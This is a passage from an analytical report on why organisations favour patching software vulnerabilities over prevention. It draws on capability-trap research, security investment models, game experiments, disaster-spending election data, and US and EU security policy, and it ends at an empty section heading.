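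Shortcuts look like success at first because capability takes time to erode. Repenning and Sterman describe a "grace period" in which supervisors who skip maintenance get more output at lower cost, until the machines wear out. In their simulations, working harder improves performance before making it worse, while working smarter makes it worse before improving it. A factory's output eventually falls, but a security team's fix count may never reveal the neglect. In the example, the count rises from 20 to 25 a week during the neglect and ends up at 25 once patching takes all the team's time, while the count of a team that chose redesign falls towards zero. Time-to-patch would eventually show the problem, because reports would arrive faster than the team could fix them.

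Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from the short-term gain. In Repenning and Sterman's example, managers need six more productive hours a week from each employee and put pressure on the staff. Employees find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and take the other four from training, experiments and process improvement. Managers attribute all six hours to extra effort, overestimating it by a factor of three, and conclude that the staff had been slacking and that pressure works. When capability later declines, they apply more pressure. A manager who demands faster patches could make the same mistake, because the patches are easier to see than the cancelled redesign.

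Employees may make this worse by hiding their shortcuts. Promotions can also spread the habit, since companies tend to reward people who rescue troubled projects, and those people then promote others like themselves. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen to his position by rescuing projects.

Repenning and Sterman (2002), in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, gave four reasons why people correct defects rather than prevent them, even when no manager is pressing them. Defects are easier to notice than their causes. Correction produces results sooner, and those results are more certain. People also want to avoid wasting the money they have already put into a defective product. The first three reasons readily apply to vulnerabilities, which come with a report and often a deadline. The fourth may apply to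 old code that a company has spent years patching.

The evidence for the trap is stronger on how it works than on how common it is. The 2002 paper rests on 64 interviews about the carmaker's two programmes, which the research team chose because one had succeeded dramatically and the other had largely failed. The interviews took place after both programmes had ended, so hindsight may have affected the answers.

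The chemical company Du Pont introduced a programme of planned maintenance at some of its plants. At those plants, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, and direct maintenance costs fell by 20%. At 23 comparable plants without the programme, the time between failures rose by only 5% per doubling, and costs rose by 7%. Repenning and Sterman do not mention random assignment, so the plants that joined may have been those with keener managers. Managers can also see the results of maintenance more easily than those of software security, because a broken pump stops working whether or not anyone is looking for faults. A fall in pump failures is therefore good evidence that maintenance helped, whereas a fall in vulnerability reports may only mean that people searched less.

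### Waiting for information

In the capability trap, people do too little worthwhile prevention because its benefits are delayed and hard to see. But sometimes a company doesn't know whether a particular defence is worth buying. Gordon (2007) made this point to a US congressional subcommittee in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*. The main benefit of security spending is the losses it prevents, which a company cannot observe. Better security also leaves the company with fewer losses to learn from.

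Gordon told the subcommittee that one partial answer was to "wait and see", an approach he had set out in 2003 with Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn. They treated the chance to delay a purchase as a *deferment option*, an idea from investment theory. Delay has value if the company cannot get its money back after buying the defence, can still buy it later, and expects to learn something useful in the meantime.

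Suppose a company can pay $100,000 for a defence that completely blocks one kind of attack. There is a 40% chance that attackers will use this attack, and if they do, it will cost the company $60,000 a year for five years. The expected loss without the defence is 40% of $300,000, or $120,000, so the defence is worth its price. But the company could wait a year and buy the defence only if an attack comes. It would then lose $60,000 in the first year and pay $100,000 for the defence, so the expected cost of waiting is 40% of $160,000, or $64,000. Waiting is cheaper because there is a 60% chance that the company will never need the defence.

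Repenning and Sterman treat the invisibility of prevention as a source of error, whereas for Gordon it can be a sound reason to hold back on spending. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) found in four case studies that companies raised their budgets only after a breach. Such companies might have been waiting sensibly or neglecting the problem, and it is hard to tell which from their spending records. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues also argued that companies would act earlier if they shared information. A company that learns from other companies' breaches has less reason to wait for its own.

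### The iterated weakest link

Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled a defender who learns from attacks over several rounds. (Rainer Böhme studies the economics of security and is not the fuzzing researcher Marcel Böhme.) The defender faces 25 possible threats and knows what a defence against each would cost, but knows only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker. The attacker knows the true costs. In every round, the attacker carries out the cheapest undefended attack, the *weakest link*, if it is profitable. The defender sees which attack was used and can block it before the next round.

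Böhme and Moore compared this defender with one who has to buy every defence at the start. The asset is worth $1 million and each successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The columns show increasing uncertainty about the attacker's costs:

| | None | Moderate | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Must buy everything at the start** | | | | |
| Defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
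| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | – | – |
| **Can add defences later** | | | | |
| Defences bought at the start | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

With moderate uncertainty, the defender who can wait buys nine defences instead of twelve and suffers more attacks, but gets a much better return by spending less on defences that were never needed. With high uncertainty, the defender who cannot wait buys nothing. So breaches can be a side effect of sensible spending. But the table does not support waiting for attacks before buying any defences, because even with very high uncertainty the best strategy starts with three.

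British payment cards are an example of the pattern Böhme and Moore describe. Banks correctly saw fraud in shops as the weakest link and introduced chip cards with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card, and did so faster than the banks had expected. Many banks then issued devices that check PINs for online transactions.

The model assumes that the defender survives every attack and learns from it which link was weakest. It also counts only the defender's own losses, not harm to customers or other companies. The case for waiting is weaker if defences need large investments up front, because with moderate uncertainty the defender should then buy more of them at the start.

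Later work favours early spending more strongly. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the weakest-link model to include secure engineering before release, as a way to reduce the defender's uncertainty and make attacks more expensive. A developer who knows a product's weak points before release has less to learn from attackers. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) looks at how much to spend rather than when. It starts from Gordon and Loeb's earlier model, in which the attacker makes no strategic choices. The best level of spending is generally much higher once the attacker can respond to the defences.

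### A defender who learns from attacks

*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) gives the strongest mathematical result in favour of reacting. It represents a company's systems as a network of points joined by routes. An attacker might go from the internet to a web server and then to a database, collecting a reward at each stop. The defender divides a fixed budget among the routes. The more budget a route has, the more it costs the attacker to use, though some routes need more budget than others for the same effect.

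In each round of the game, the defender sets the budget, the attacker chooses a path knowing that budget in full, and the defender then sees the path. The reactive defender starts out knowing nothing about the network and, after each attack, moves budget towards the path the attacker used and away from the others. These shifts get smaller as the defender sees more attacks, so one late attack doesn't change the budget much.

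Barth and colleagues compared this defender with a proactive one who knows the whole network but must choose one division of the budget and keep it. They proved that the attacker's average profit per round against the reactive defender exceeds the profit against any such fixed defence by at most

B√(ln E / 2T) + B(ln E + m)/T

where B is the budget, E the number of routes, T the number of attacks, and m a term that depends on how hard the routes are to defend. Both parts shrink towards zero as T grows. If there are 100 routes and m is 1, the limit is about 5% of the budget after 1,000 attacks and 21% after 100. After ten attacks it is more than the whole budget, so the guarantee is worth little to a company that suffers only a few attacks.

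The reactive defender can even do better than a proactive one who misjudges what attackers want. Suppose there are ten equally exposed targets and only one is valuable. A proactive defender who doesn't know which one is valuable will protect all ten equally, so the valuable target gets a tenth of the budget. The attacker's return is ten times what it would be if the defender had known. A reactive defender learns which target is valuable by watching where the attacks go.

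The proof assumes that no single attack is catastrophic, that the defender sees the attacks, and that money and staff can move between tasks without penalty. It also assumes that each extra unit of budget raises the attacker's cost by the same amount, so either defender in the model can make a route expensive but cannot remove it, as a redesign that eliminates a vulnerability class would. The proof therefore compares two ways of spreading a budget over the same weaknesses, rather than patching with redesign.

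It also does not justify rewarding people for the number of bugs they fix. Barth and colleagues say that chasing individual bugs is probably ineffective, and they advise companies to weigh the whole history of attacks rather than overreact to the latest. Their learning defender responds to attacks, whereas many fixes start with a report from a researcher. In one of their examples, a software company finds five equally severe vulnerabilities by fuzzing. A reactive defender might put more resources into the one that attackers use, but a fix count gives equal credit for fixing each of them.

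### When reacting makes sense

Reacting and patching are different things. The models of waiting are about when to spend money, and a company that waits for an attack can respond to it with a redesign. The earlier example of a $100,000 defence shows what waiting depends on. Buying it at once always costs $100,000. The table changes one assumption at a time:

| | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|
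| Original example | 40% × ($60,000 + $100,000) = $64,000 |
| The first year's attacks cost $200,000 | 40% × ($200,000 + $100,000) = $120,000 |
| The company never notices the attacks | 40% × (5 × $60,000) = $120,000 |
| The defence costs $220,000 if bought later | 40% × ($60,000 + $220,000) = $112,000 |

Waiting is cheaper only in the first row, where the company can absorb the loss, learn from the attack and still buy the defence at a reasonable price.

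Barth and colleagues have in mind losses from which a company can usually recover, such as the theft of some credit card numbers. They say reaction is unsuitable for catastrophic attacks because there is no next round in which to use the lesson. A company can also wait too long when others bear part of the loss. If attacks cost $200,000 in the first year but $140,000 of that falls on customers, the company counts only its own $60,000, as in the first row, and waits, although acting at once would be better for everyone combined.

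A defender learns from attacks only if it notices them and they help predict later ones. The company apparently learned nothing from the early attacks on the cPanel login flaw for about two months, because it did not know about them. A company with good monitoring that faces frequent, similar attacks is in a much better position to wait.

Repair is easy for a company that runs one copy of its own website and can change it the same day. It is much harder for software like PHP, where the developers can release a fix but thousands of other people have to install it. Prevention can also get harder with time. A team can choose a memory-safe language fairly easily at the start of a project, but switching may take years once it has millions of lines of code. It therefore makes more sense to delay adding a firewall rule than to delay choosing a memory-safe language.

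A company that waits must also keep enough spare capacity to act on what it learns, and the capability trap can take that capacity away. The team that dropped redesign for four weeks had no time for it about ten weeks later. Even if the team had then learned from an attack exactly which interface to replace, replacing that interface would have meant leaving other vulnerabilities unpatched.

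## Experiments and election data on whether people value prevention

The capability trap depends on people misjudging work whose benefits are delayed. Researchers can test for this misjudgment more easily in a game than in a company, because the game's designer knows what each choice is worth. Jalali, Siegel and Madnick (2018) built such a game around security spending for *Decision-making and biases in cybersecurity capability development*.

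### A game with slow defences

Each player managed security at an imaginary company for five simulated years. They could put up to 5% of the IT budget into each of three capabilities. Prevention kept computer systems from becoming vulnerable, detection found vulnerable or attacked systems, and response repaired them. Players aimed for the highest total profit, and money spent on security could not be used to make profits. They set the three percentages, advanced the game by 12 months, looked at the profit graph and adjusted their spending for the next year.

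The company started with no security capabilities, and spending built them up only gradually. In the model, a system took about six months to become vulnerable, and staff took about another six to notice. After an attack, discovery and repair took about two months each. Every company was attacked five times. Players who invested early earned less at first and more later, while those who waited for an attack had to build their defences as further attacks arrived.

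Players had ten minutes on a level with attacks at fixed times and another ten on a level with attacks at random times. They could replay the five years as often as they liked in that time, and nobody told them that the levels differed. One group of players were professionals at a cybersecurity conference, and the other were master's students with no experience in IT or security. Together they completed 1,479 runs.

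| | Professionals | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 38 | 29 |
| Average experience | 15 years | None |
| Completed runs | 792 | 687 |
| Correlation between number of runs and best score, fixed attacks | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| The same, random attacks | 0.32 | 0.34 |

The professionals' best scores were not significantly better than the students' on either level, and Jalali and colleagues concluded that experience had not helped the professionals understand delays. With so few players, the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it doesn't show that the groups were equally good.

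The study also found that players who completed more runs achieved better best scores, a correlation that was statistically significant for professionals but not for students. Jalali and colleagues took this to mean that professionals were better at learning the need for early investment. But the students' correlations were slightly larger, and the usual test would count a correlation of 0.39 among 29 players as just significant, although the paper does not mark it as such. Best score is also a poor measure of learning, because a player who chose percentages at random would tend to get a better best score from twelve attempts than from six.

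Jalali and colleagues also tracked how each player's scores changed from run to run. The professionals who improved most against fixed attacks were among those who improved least against random ones. They may have learned one sequence of attacks rather than a general lesson to invest early, though chance could explain some of the reversal.

The game suggests that years in security do not automatically teach people when to invest. It can't show that metrics make software firms neglect prevention, because nobody in the game received credit for fixes. It compared early spending with late spending, not redesign with patching, and a player who spent only on prevention would have done badly. Because five attacks always came, the game also left out the main reason to wait in Gordon's model, that an attack may never happen.

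### What teams buy first

Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues (2021), in *The best laid plans or lack thereof*, studied a tabletop game in which teams protect a small hydroelectric company. In each of four rounds, a team gets $100,000 to spend on defences from a list, each costing $20,000 to $50,000. After every round, a game master reads out the attacks that the team's choices let through. A national public organisation ran 208 sessions with 948 players, who included security specialists, police officers, company directors and students.

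About 30% of the teams bankrupted the company. No profession did significantly better or worse than the rest, and teams with mixed backgrounds did no better than teams of one profession.

Every option was a security purchase, so the game doesn't show whether people would choose prevention over a new product. But some purchases were closer to prevention than others. Upgrading a computer removes weaknesses from it, whereas a firewall puts a barrier in front of it. All 208 teams bought a firewall for the power plant, usually in the first round, but only 148 upgraded the office computers, on average in the third round. Part of the delay came from the rules, which required teams to buy an audit before any upgrades.

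Recordings of eight teams of security specialists suggest that habit mattered too. Several teams treated firewalls as obviously necessary without discussing what the firewalls would stop. One team decided against upgrades because it could add "a further level of security" instead. Only one of the eight worked systematically through who might attack and how.

The organisers wrote the attacks to match the priorities of a government security scheme, so a team did well if it shared those priorities. The game is therefore better evidence of what people buy first than of whether they choose badly. If software managers behave similarly, some may prefer add-on defences because those are familiar, and changing the metrics would not be enough to change their choices.

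### Security against growth

In *Threats & Trade-offs*, Stsiampkouskaya, Kundu and colleagues (2025) had 32 postgraduates on a cybersecurity course play a newer board game in seven teams. Each team ran a start-up selling a device that reads data from patients' smart pills. To win, it needed £200,000 in game money, 15 customers and no debts. Defences competed with product development and marketing for the team's money, and the team drew an attack card at the end of each round.

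One purchase closely resembles the choice between prevention and repair. A standard reader cost £4,000, while a "secure-by-design" reader cost £10,000 and stopped attacks that exploited memory errors. Six of the seven teams bought the standard reader first and added the secure one later, between the third and twelfth rounds, paying £14,000 for both. At least three of the 13 attack cards described attacks that only the secure reader would stop. Each of these attacks could lower customer satisfaction by a point, and a team had to pay £20,000 to regain a point.

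In hindsight, buying the secure reader at the outset would usually have been better. But the teams did not know which attacks were in the deck, and some had little money in the first round. The cheap reader let them start selling. A software start-up may put off a safer design for the same reason, and the game can't be used to tell a shortage of cash from a failure to value prevention.

The teams' conversations show both attitudes. One player wanted defences in place before the company had many customers. A player on another team argued against buying more because "we've been lucky with the draws". Players returned each attack card to the deck after use, so a lucky run did not make the next draw safer.

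Seven teams are too few to estimate how common either attitude is, and Stsiampkouskaya and colleagues had no comparison group. The setting may also have encouraged spending on security. One player said afterwards that the team had bought defences because it was playing a game, and that in real life finding customers first would have made more sense.

### Voters and disaster spending

Election data avoid the artificial setting of these games, although voters' choices are less like a software firm's than the players' choices are. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of damage from storms, floods and other disasters. They also included federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in each county over the three years before each election. Relief included payments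 to farmers for lost crops and grants for clearing debris, while preparedness included flood control and planning for earthquakes.

Counties differ in many ways that affect their votes, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time and removed the national swing in each election. They also controlled for disaster damage and the previous vote share of the president's party in the county. The table converts their estimates into the change in that party's vote share if spending rose from $1 to $10 per person. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

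| Type of spending | Change in vote share, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| All relief | +0.77 | +0.33 to +1.22 |
| All preparedness | −0.23 | −0.58 to +0.12 |
| Relief paid to individuals | +0.89 | +0.46 to +1.32 |
| Relief for shared purposes | −0.09 | −0.62 to +0.45 |

Voters rewarded relief spending with about one extra vote for every $27,000. They did not detectably reward preparedness spending, and the range of uncertainty rules out an effect close to the one estimated for relief.

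Preparedness nevertheless seems to have been a very good investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles was associated with about 0.105% less disaster damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49.4 million. The extra spending was about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in a single cycle. Healy and Malhotra estimated a total saving of about $15 per dollar when they included later cycles, assuming 4% annual interest and a 6% annual loss in the projects' effectiveness.

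Statistical error alone means the return could be anywhere from about $3 to $27. The estimate is also an average over past projects, so the next project might return less if officials had already chosen the best ones. But even at the low end, preparedness saved more than it cost. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion a year on relief.

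Healy and Malhotra's other results complicate the obvious explanation that voters can see relief but not a flood that never happened. Clearing debris seemed to win no votes although anyone could see it, and larger preparedness projects, which should have been easier to notice, won no more votes than small ones. Voters responded to relief only when the money went to individuals. They may have preferred money for themselves to public projects, but the data can't settle this because only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals.

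The study shows that prevention can have a high return without rewarding the people who pay for it. It is weaker evidence about decisions inside a software company, where a manager can ask engineers what a redesign achieved and may have to deal with the consequences. Customers and shareholders are more like the voters, since they judge a company's security from outside and seldom study its code. If a firm's leaders care mainly about what these outsiders notice, they could neglect prevention even when their engineers have explained its value.

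### When people back prevention

People can favour prevention much more when asked directly. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Among those who received no extra information, the median person gave 48% to preparedness. From 1985 to 2010, the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness, so preparedness received about 3% of the total.

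Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen group that better preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. People who were not told this gave preparedness $44.4 million on average, and the informed group gave it $5.25 million more. Even such a dramatic example moved only about a twentieth of the budget. People who had lived through disasters were no keener on preparedness than others, but people who described themselves as patient were somewhat keener.

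The survey and voting data may differ so much because survey answers have no real consequences, and because the question prompted people to consider preparedness when they might never have thought about it at an election. A software company could prompt managers in a similar way by having them divide a budget explicitly between repair and redesign, with an estimate of what each would save. The survey gives some reason to expect a more balanced split, but it didn't test managers or involve real money.

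Some evidence also suggests that voters reward prevention when they can see it. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for disaster preparation and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. The Democrats held the presidency at the time, and Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democratic vote share from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9% higher in the counties that took part. They call this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote.

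Fear can have a similar effect for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of California's voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control, including many who lived far from the levees it would repair. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named flood defences as one of their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named them as the top concern. The two questions differed, so the real fall was probably smaller. A company that approves a redesign after a breach might similarly lose interest before the work is finished.

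### Judging decisions by their results

Even someone who wants to reward good prevention may judge it by what happened afterwards. Psychologists call this *outcome bias*, after Jonathan Baron and John Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In their experiments, students read descriptions of medical decisions and monetary gambles, together with the results. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, but they still rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the decision turned out well. Those who were asked said that the outcome should not count.

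This bias can work against prevention when attacks are rare. Suppose a $100,000 redesign would stop an attack that has a 10% chance of happening and would cost $2 million. Skipping the redesign saves $100,000 but adds an expected loss of $200,000. Yet if 100 companies skip it, about 90 will not be attacked and will seem to have saved money, so boards that judge by results would praise those companies' managers for a poor decision.

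But outcomes are sometimes fair evidence of how well someone made a decision. Baron and Hershey's students had all the relevant information, whereas a board may not know how carefully a manager weighed the risks, so a breach gives it some reason to suspect carelessness. The experiments show that people are biased when they rate individual decisions, and a software firm could reduce this bias by recording the reasons for a decision before anyone knows the result.

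Voters also respond to outcomes that politicians cannot control. *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting* (Healy and Malhotra, 2010) found that voters punish the president's party for economic damage from tornadoes. Gasper and Reeves (2011) found a similar penalty for severe weather damage in elections for president and governor, but a much larger response to what officials did about it. In principle, such penalties give politicians a reason to invest in prevention, since less damage should mean fewer lost votes. But in the 2009 study of disaster spending, the penalty for damage was too small to distinguish from zero.

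A *near miss* is an event that could easily have ended in failure but, by luck, did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people judge such events. Participants read about a manager of an unmanned space mission who, under time pressure, had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version the mission went smoothly, in another the flaw caused a problem but the spacecraft survived by chance, and in a third the mission failed. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and much lower after the failure.

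Software managers also have to decide whether to delay a release for another review, so this experiment is closer to their work than the voting data are. It measured people's opinions of a fictional manager rather than budgets, but it suggests how a company could promote someone whose shortcuts had not yet caused a disaster. Companies sometimes treat a near miss as a warning, as Google did with a memory bug that almost shipped in Android, but they can do this only if they find out about the flaw.

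## Surveys and official records of what organisations measured and paid for

In the experiments, people judged fictional managers or spent hypothetical money. Interviews, government rules and hospital data show which numbers real organisations relied on, and sometimes what persuaded them to pay.

### What security chiefs counted

Moore, Dynes and Chang (2015), in *Identifying How Firms Manage Cybersecurity Investment*, interviewed 40 executives, mostly chief information security officers (CISOs), at large firms and government bodies. The executives had many metrics, but most of these measured daily operations, such as how many machines lacked a patch or how many employees had fallen for a test phishing email. Only a few executives used a numerical return on investment to set priorities. One CISO avoided telling the board that there was a 20% chance of a $20 million breach within five years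 because he thought the argument wouldn't persuade executives. With such an estimate, a board could compare the cost of a redesign with an expected loss of $4 million.

When Moore and colleagues asked the executives how they set priorities, the most common answers were industry best practice and formal frameworks, which are structured ways of listing risks and defences. Past attacks on their own firm came third, and quantitative measures came fourth. The executives therefore probably didn't base many budgets directly on fix counts, but the counts could still affect what people worked on. One government official graded divisions on 20 metrics, including patch times, and the divisions started competing for better grades.

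Visible failures brought in money. Most of the executives had strong support from senior managers, and most of those who did attributed it to recent breaches in the news. A government CISO who needed money outside the three-year budget cycle would look for vulnerabilities in the agency's systems and demonstrate them to senior managers. Five executives said they lacked support. Their firms had not had a recent security problem and saw no need to do more than regulations required. The legibility gap would predict this, but those firms might also have been sensibly waiting to invest, as in Gordon's model.

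The interviews also include a case in which early work earned credit. A CISO at a financial firm ran a code review programme for nine months and calculated that catching flaws early saved the firm $1–2 million. Code review finds flaws rather than preventing them, but a company could make a similar calculation for a redesign if it knew what its past flaws had cost.

Moore and colleagues call their findings exploratory. IBM sponsored the study and recruited most of the participants, who mainly bought and ran software rather than wrote it. Few of them could have chosen a safer programming language for the products they used.

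Boards may also steer security chiefs towards numbers about past events. In interviews for *Inexpert Supervision*, experts said that boards without security knowledge often asked "How are we doing?" or, after an attack in the news, "Could that happen to us?" Security chiefs can easily answer the first question by showing that patch times have fallen, and they can use the second to ask for money to defend against the latest attack.

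Software makers have more control over prevention. *The current state of security* (2024), an interview study of the German software industry, found that companies mostly evaluated security with code analysis, scans for known CVEs and penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. All of these look for flaws in existing software. The companies were adopting "security by design", but mainly by collecting and managing security requirements, and the study found no sign that they systematically checked their designs. A team that improved its design would therefore have had no routine way to record the improvement. But this doesn't show that companies did less design work because of the other checks.

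### How people gamed the counts

Vulnerability counts can change without the software changing. *Potential Abuse of Metrics and Economic Value of Metrics*, an undated paper that takes a software vendor's point of view, describes a development organisation where management counted open bug reports every Friday at noon. Product managers closed bugs at about 11 a.m. and reopened them that afternoon. This wasted time and made the count useless, but it did not necessarily take effort away from prevention.

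In the paper's more relevant example, of a narrow fix, pressing Ctrl-X crashes a program because it doesn't check its input properly. A developer whose manager measures speed can block Ctrl-X and close the report without repairing the input check. Other inputs then cause further reports, and each gets another quick fix. As in the multitask model, effort moves from fixing the cause to the work that the manager measures. The paper presents the Friday count as a real case, but the Ctrl-X story only as an illustration.

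It also suggests tracking whether a security bug is reopened because the first fix was inadequate. This would help only if the team filed the next crash under the old report. If Ctrl-Y caused the same crash and the team opened a new report, the first fix would still look successful and the team could count two fixes.

Publishing vulnerability totals also tempts vendors to stop looking, since a vendor that finds 80% of its vulnerabilities itself can cut its total by 80% that way. According to the paper, some vendors competed publicly on low bug numbers while silencing the outside researchers they had hired and fixing flaws without disclosing them.

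Chess argued in *Metrics That Matter*, around 2005, that most companies had no idea what would happen if they halved or doubled their security budgets. Chess worked for Fortify, and the paper recommends source code analysis, so it is partly an argument for a kind of product. But it also identifies a practical problem with penetration tests. Testers have limited time and need to find a few serious flaws to justify their fee. Developers get little feedback, so later tests often find the same types of flaw again. A company could pay for such tests every year and build up a list of repairs without changing how its developers write code.

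Chess also gave an example of prevention that showed up in a count. Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 in its first year and 24 for Windows Server 2003, which it had built with a new security process covering design, coding and testing. The 61% fall suggests that the process helped, though it included finding bugs before release as well as preventing them. Managers also have to wait five or six years for the next comparison if that is how often their company releases an operating system.

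### Deadlines for flaws that attackers use

In November 2021, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to fix vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. CISA (2021) announced the order, Binding Operational Directive 22-01, together with the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a public list with a deadline for each entry. Agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

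The catalogue gave agencies a much shorter list than severity scores did. In July 2022 it had 787 entries, while 56,342 vulnerabilities had high or critical scores, according to Bokan's *Binding Operational Directive 22-01*. An agency that worked from the catalogue responded to what attackers did, much like the learning defender in Barth and colleagues' model.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that ties deadlines more closely to risk. ExecutiveGov lists four criteria: whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can fully automate an attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies must fix the most urgent flaws within three days and others within 14 or 60 days, while the least urgent can wait for the next scheduled upgrade. An analysis at one large agency put 1% of vulnerabilities in the three-day group and found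 that 60% could wait for a scheduled upgrade, according to Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days*.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new deadlines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for its matching rules (FedRAMP, 2026).

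According to Verizon's annual breach reports, cited by Paubox, organisations fully fixed 38% of the catalogue's vulnerabilities in 2024. In the 2026 edition, the share was 26%, with a median repair time of 43 days. These figures cover organisations generally, so they don't show whether the directive's deadlines sped up repairs at federal agencies, which could have become faster while other organisations slowed down. A useful test would compare how quickly agencies and similar organisations outside the directive fixed the same flaws, before and after CISA listed them.

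The patching deadlines don't measure prevention, partly because they apply to organisations that use software and usually can't redesign it. But these organisations can change how their systems are set up. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that agencies cannot patch everything but can remove unnecessary access rights, so that a successful attacker can reach less. BeyondTrust sells tools for managing such rights, so it has an interest in this advice. Even so, an agency that followed it would become safer without improving its patching record.

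### A pledge that includes prevention

CISA's Secure by Design pledge is aimed at software makers, who can prevent vulnerabilities. It began in May 2024 with 68 companies. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026) lists its seven goals:

- wider use of multifactor authentication, which asks users for more than a password
- fewer default passwords
- fewer vulnerabilities of entire classes
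- faster or wider adoption of patches by customers
- a published policy for receiving vulnerability reports
- better CVE records
- better evidence for customers investigating an intrusion

The goals on default passwords and vulnerability classes count as prevention in the sense used here. The goals on patches, vulnerability reports and CVE records mainly support finding and fixing flaws. Multifactor authentication limits what an attacker can do with a stolen password.

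CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* listed 267 companies in November 2024, and Bright Defense counted 367 in July 2026. In late 2024, a CISA adviser who helped lead the project said it had exceeded expectations (The Record, *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*). Outsiders had little means of checking, because the pledge is voluntary and CISA neither enforces nor verifies it.

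In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* listed only ten companies and linked to 15 titled reports or announcements. At least seven of these were about passwords or multifactor authentication. One title, from the internet company Cloudflare, was about reducing vulnerability classes. Some of the more general reports may also have covered classes, but companies had good reason to start with authentication. They can count how many accounts use multifactor authentication and publish the percentage. To show that a vulnerability class is shrinking, they need past data and must search about as hard each year. Some protective measures are therefore almost as easy to document as patches, and a company that wants quick evidence of progress will probably choose those measures.

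The pledge was also weaker than CISA first intended. Cybersecurity Dive reported that companies objected to firmer commitments and complained that the agency was trying to regulate them. The project's future was put in doubt when its leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025. In November 2026 they launched a nonprofit, which they announced in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* (Zabierek and Lord, 2026). It plans to measure the state of software security and press for changes in software makers' incentives.

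CISA has continued to argue for removing whole classes of vulnerability. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the agency's August 2026 review found that 41.5% of entries in its exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue belonged to types that had been among the 25 most dangerous almost every year since 2019. Familiar types of flaw therefore still matter to attackers, but the finding does not show how many flaws the pledge prevented, because the catalogue contains only flaws that remained and were exploited.

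### Evidence of repair and prevention under EU law

As adopted in 2024, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report when they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. This duty applies from 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

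The Act also requires manufacturers to design products securely and to document a risk assessment. Under the 2024 text, these duties start in December 2027, 15 months after the duty to report exploited flaws.

| | Who it covers | Evidence of repair | Evidence of prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| US patching directives | Federal civilian agencies | Progress on vulnerabilities against deadlines | No measure of prevented vulnerabilities |
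| Secure by Design pledge | Companies that choose to sign | Patch adoption and CVE records | Fewer vulnerabilities of a class, on the company's own measure |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products sold in the EU | Reports on exploited vulnerabilities and their remedies | Risk assessment and technical documentation |

A regulator can easily establish that a report arrived a day late, but deciding whether a company's design was careful enough takes expert judgement, and experts may disagree. Companies therefore have a reason to put tasks with deadlines first, even if the law treats both duties as equally important.

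Documentation can still be informative. *sec-certs* (2023) studied more than 25 years of Common Criteria certificates, which record how rigorously a laboratory evaluated a product. For most categories of requirement, products held to stricter requirements tended to have fewer and less severe vulnerabilities. The stricter process may have prevented flaws, but those products may also have been simpler or attracted fewer bug hunters. The study also warns of a conflict of interest, because vendors pay the laboratories that evaluate their products.

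Companies have become easier to contact about security flaws. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) examined 40 companies from Germany's DAX share index. In 2023, 20 of them had a public disclosure programme or a standard contact file for researchers, and 37 did in the later count. New EU rules may have encouraged this, but the count had no comparison group to test it. More contact points will probably bring in more reports, whether or not the software becomes more secure.

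### The White House's call for better measures

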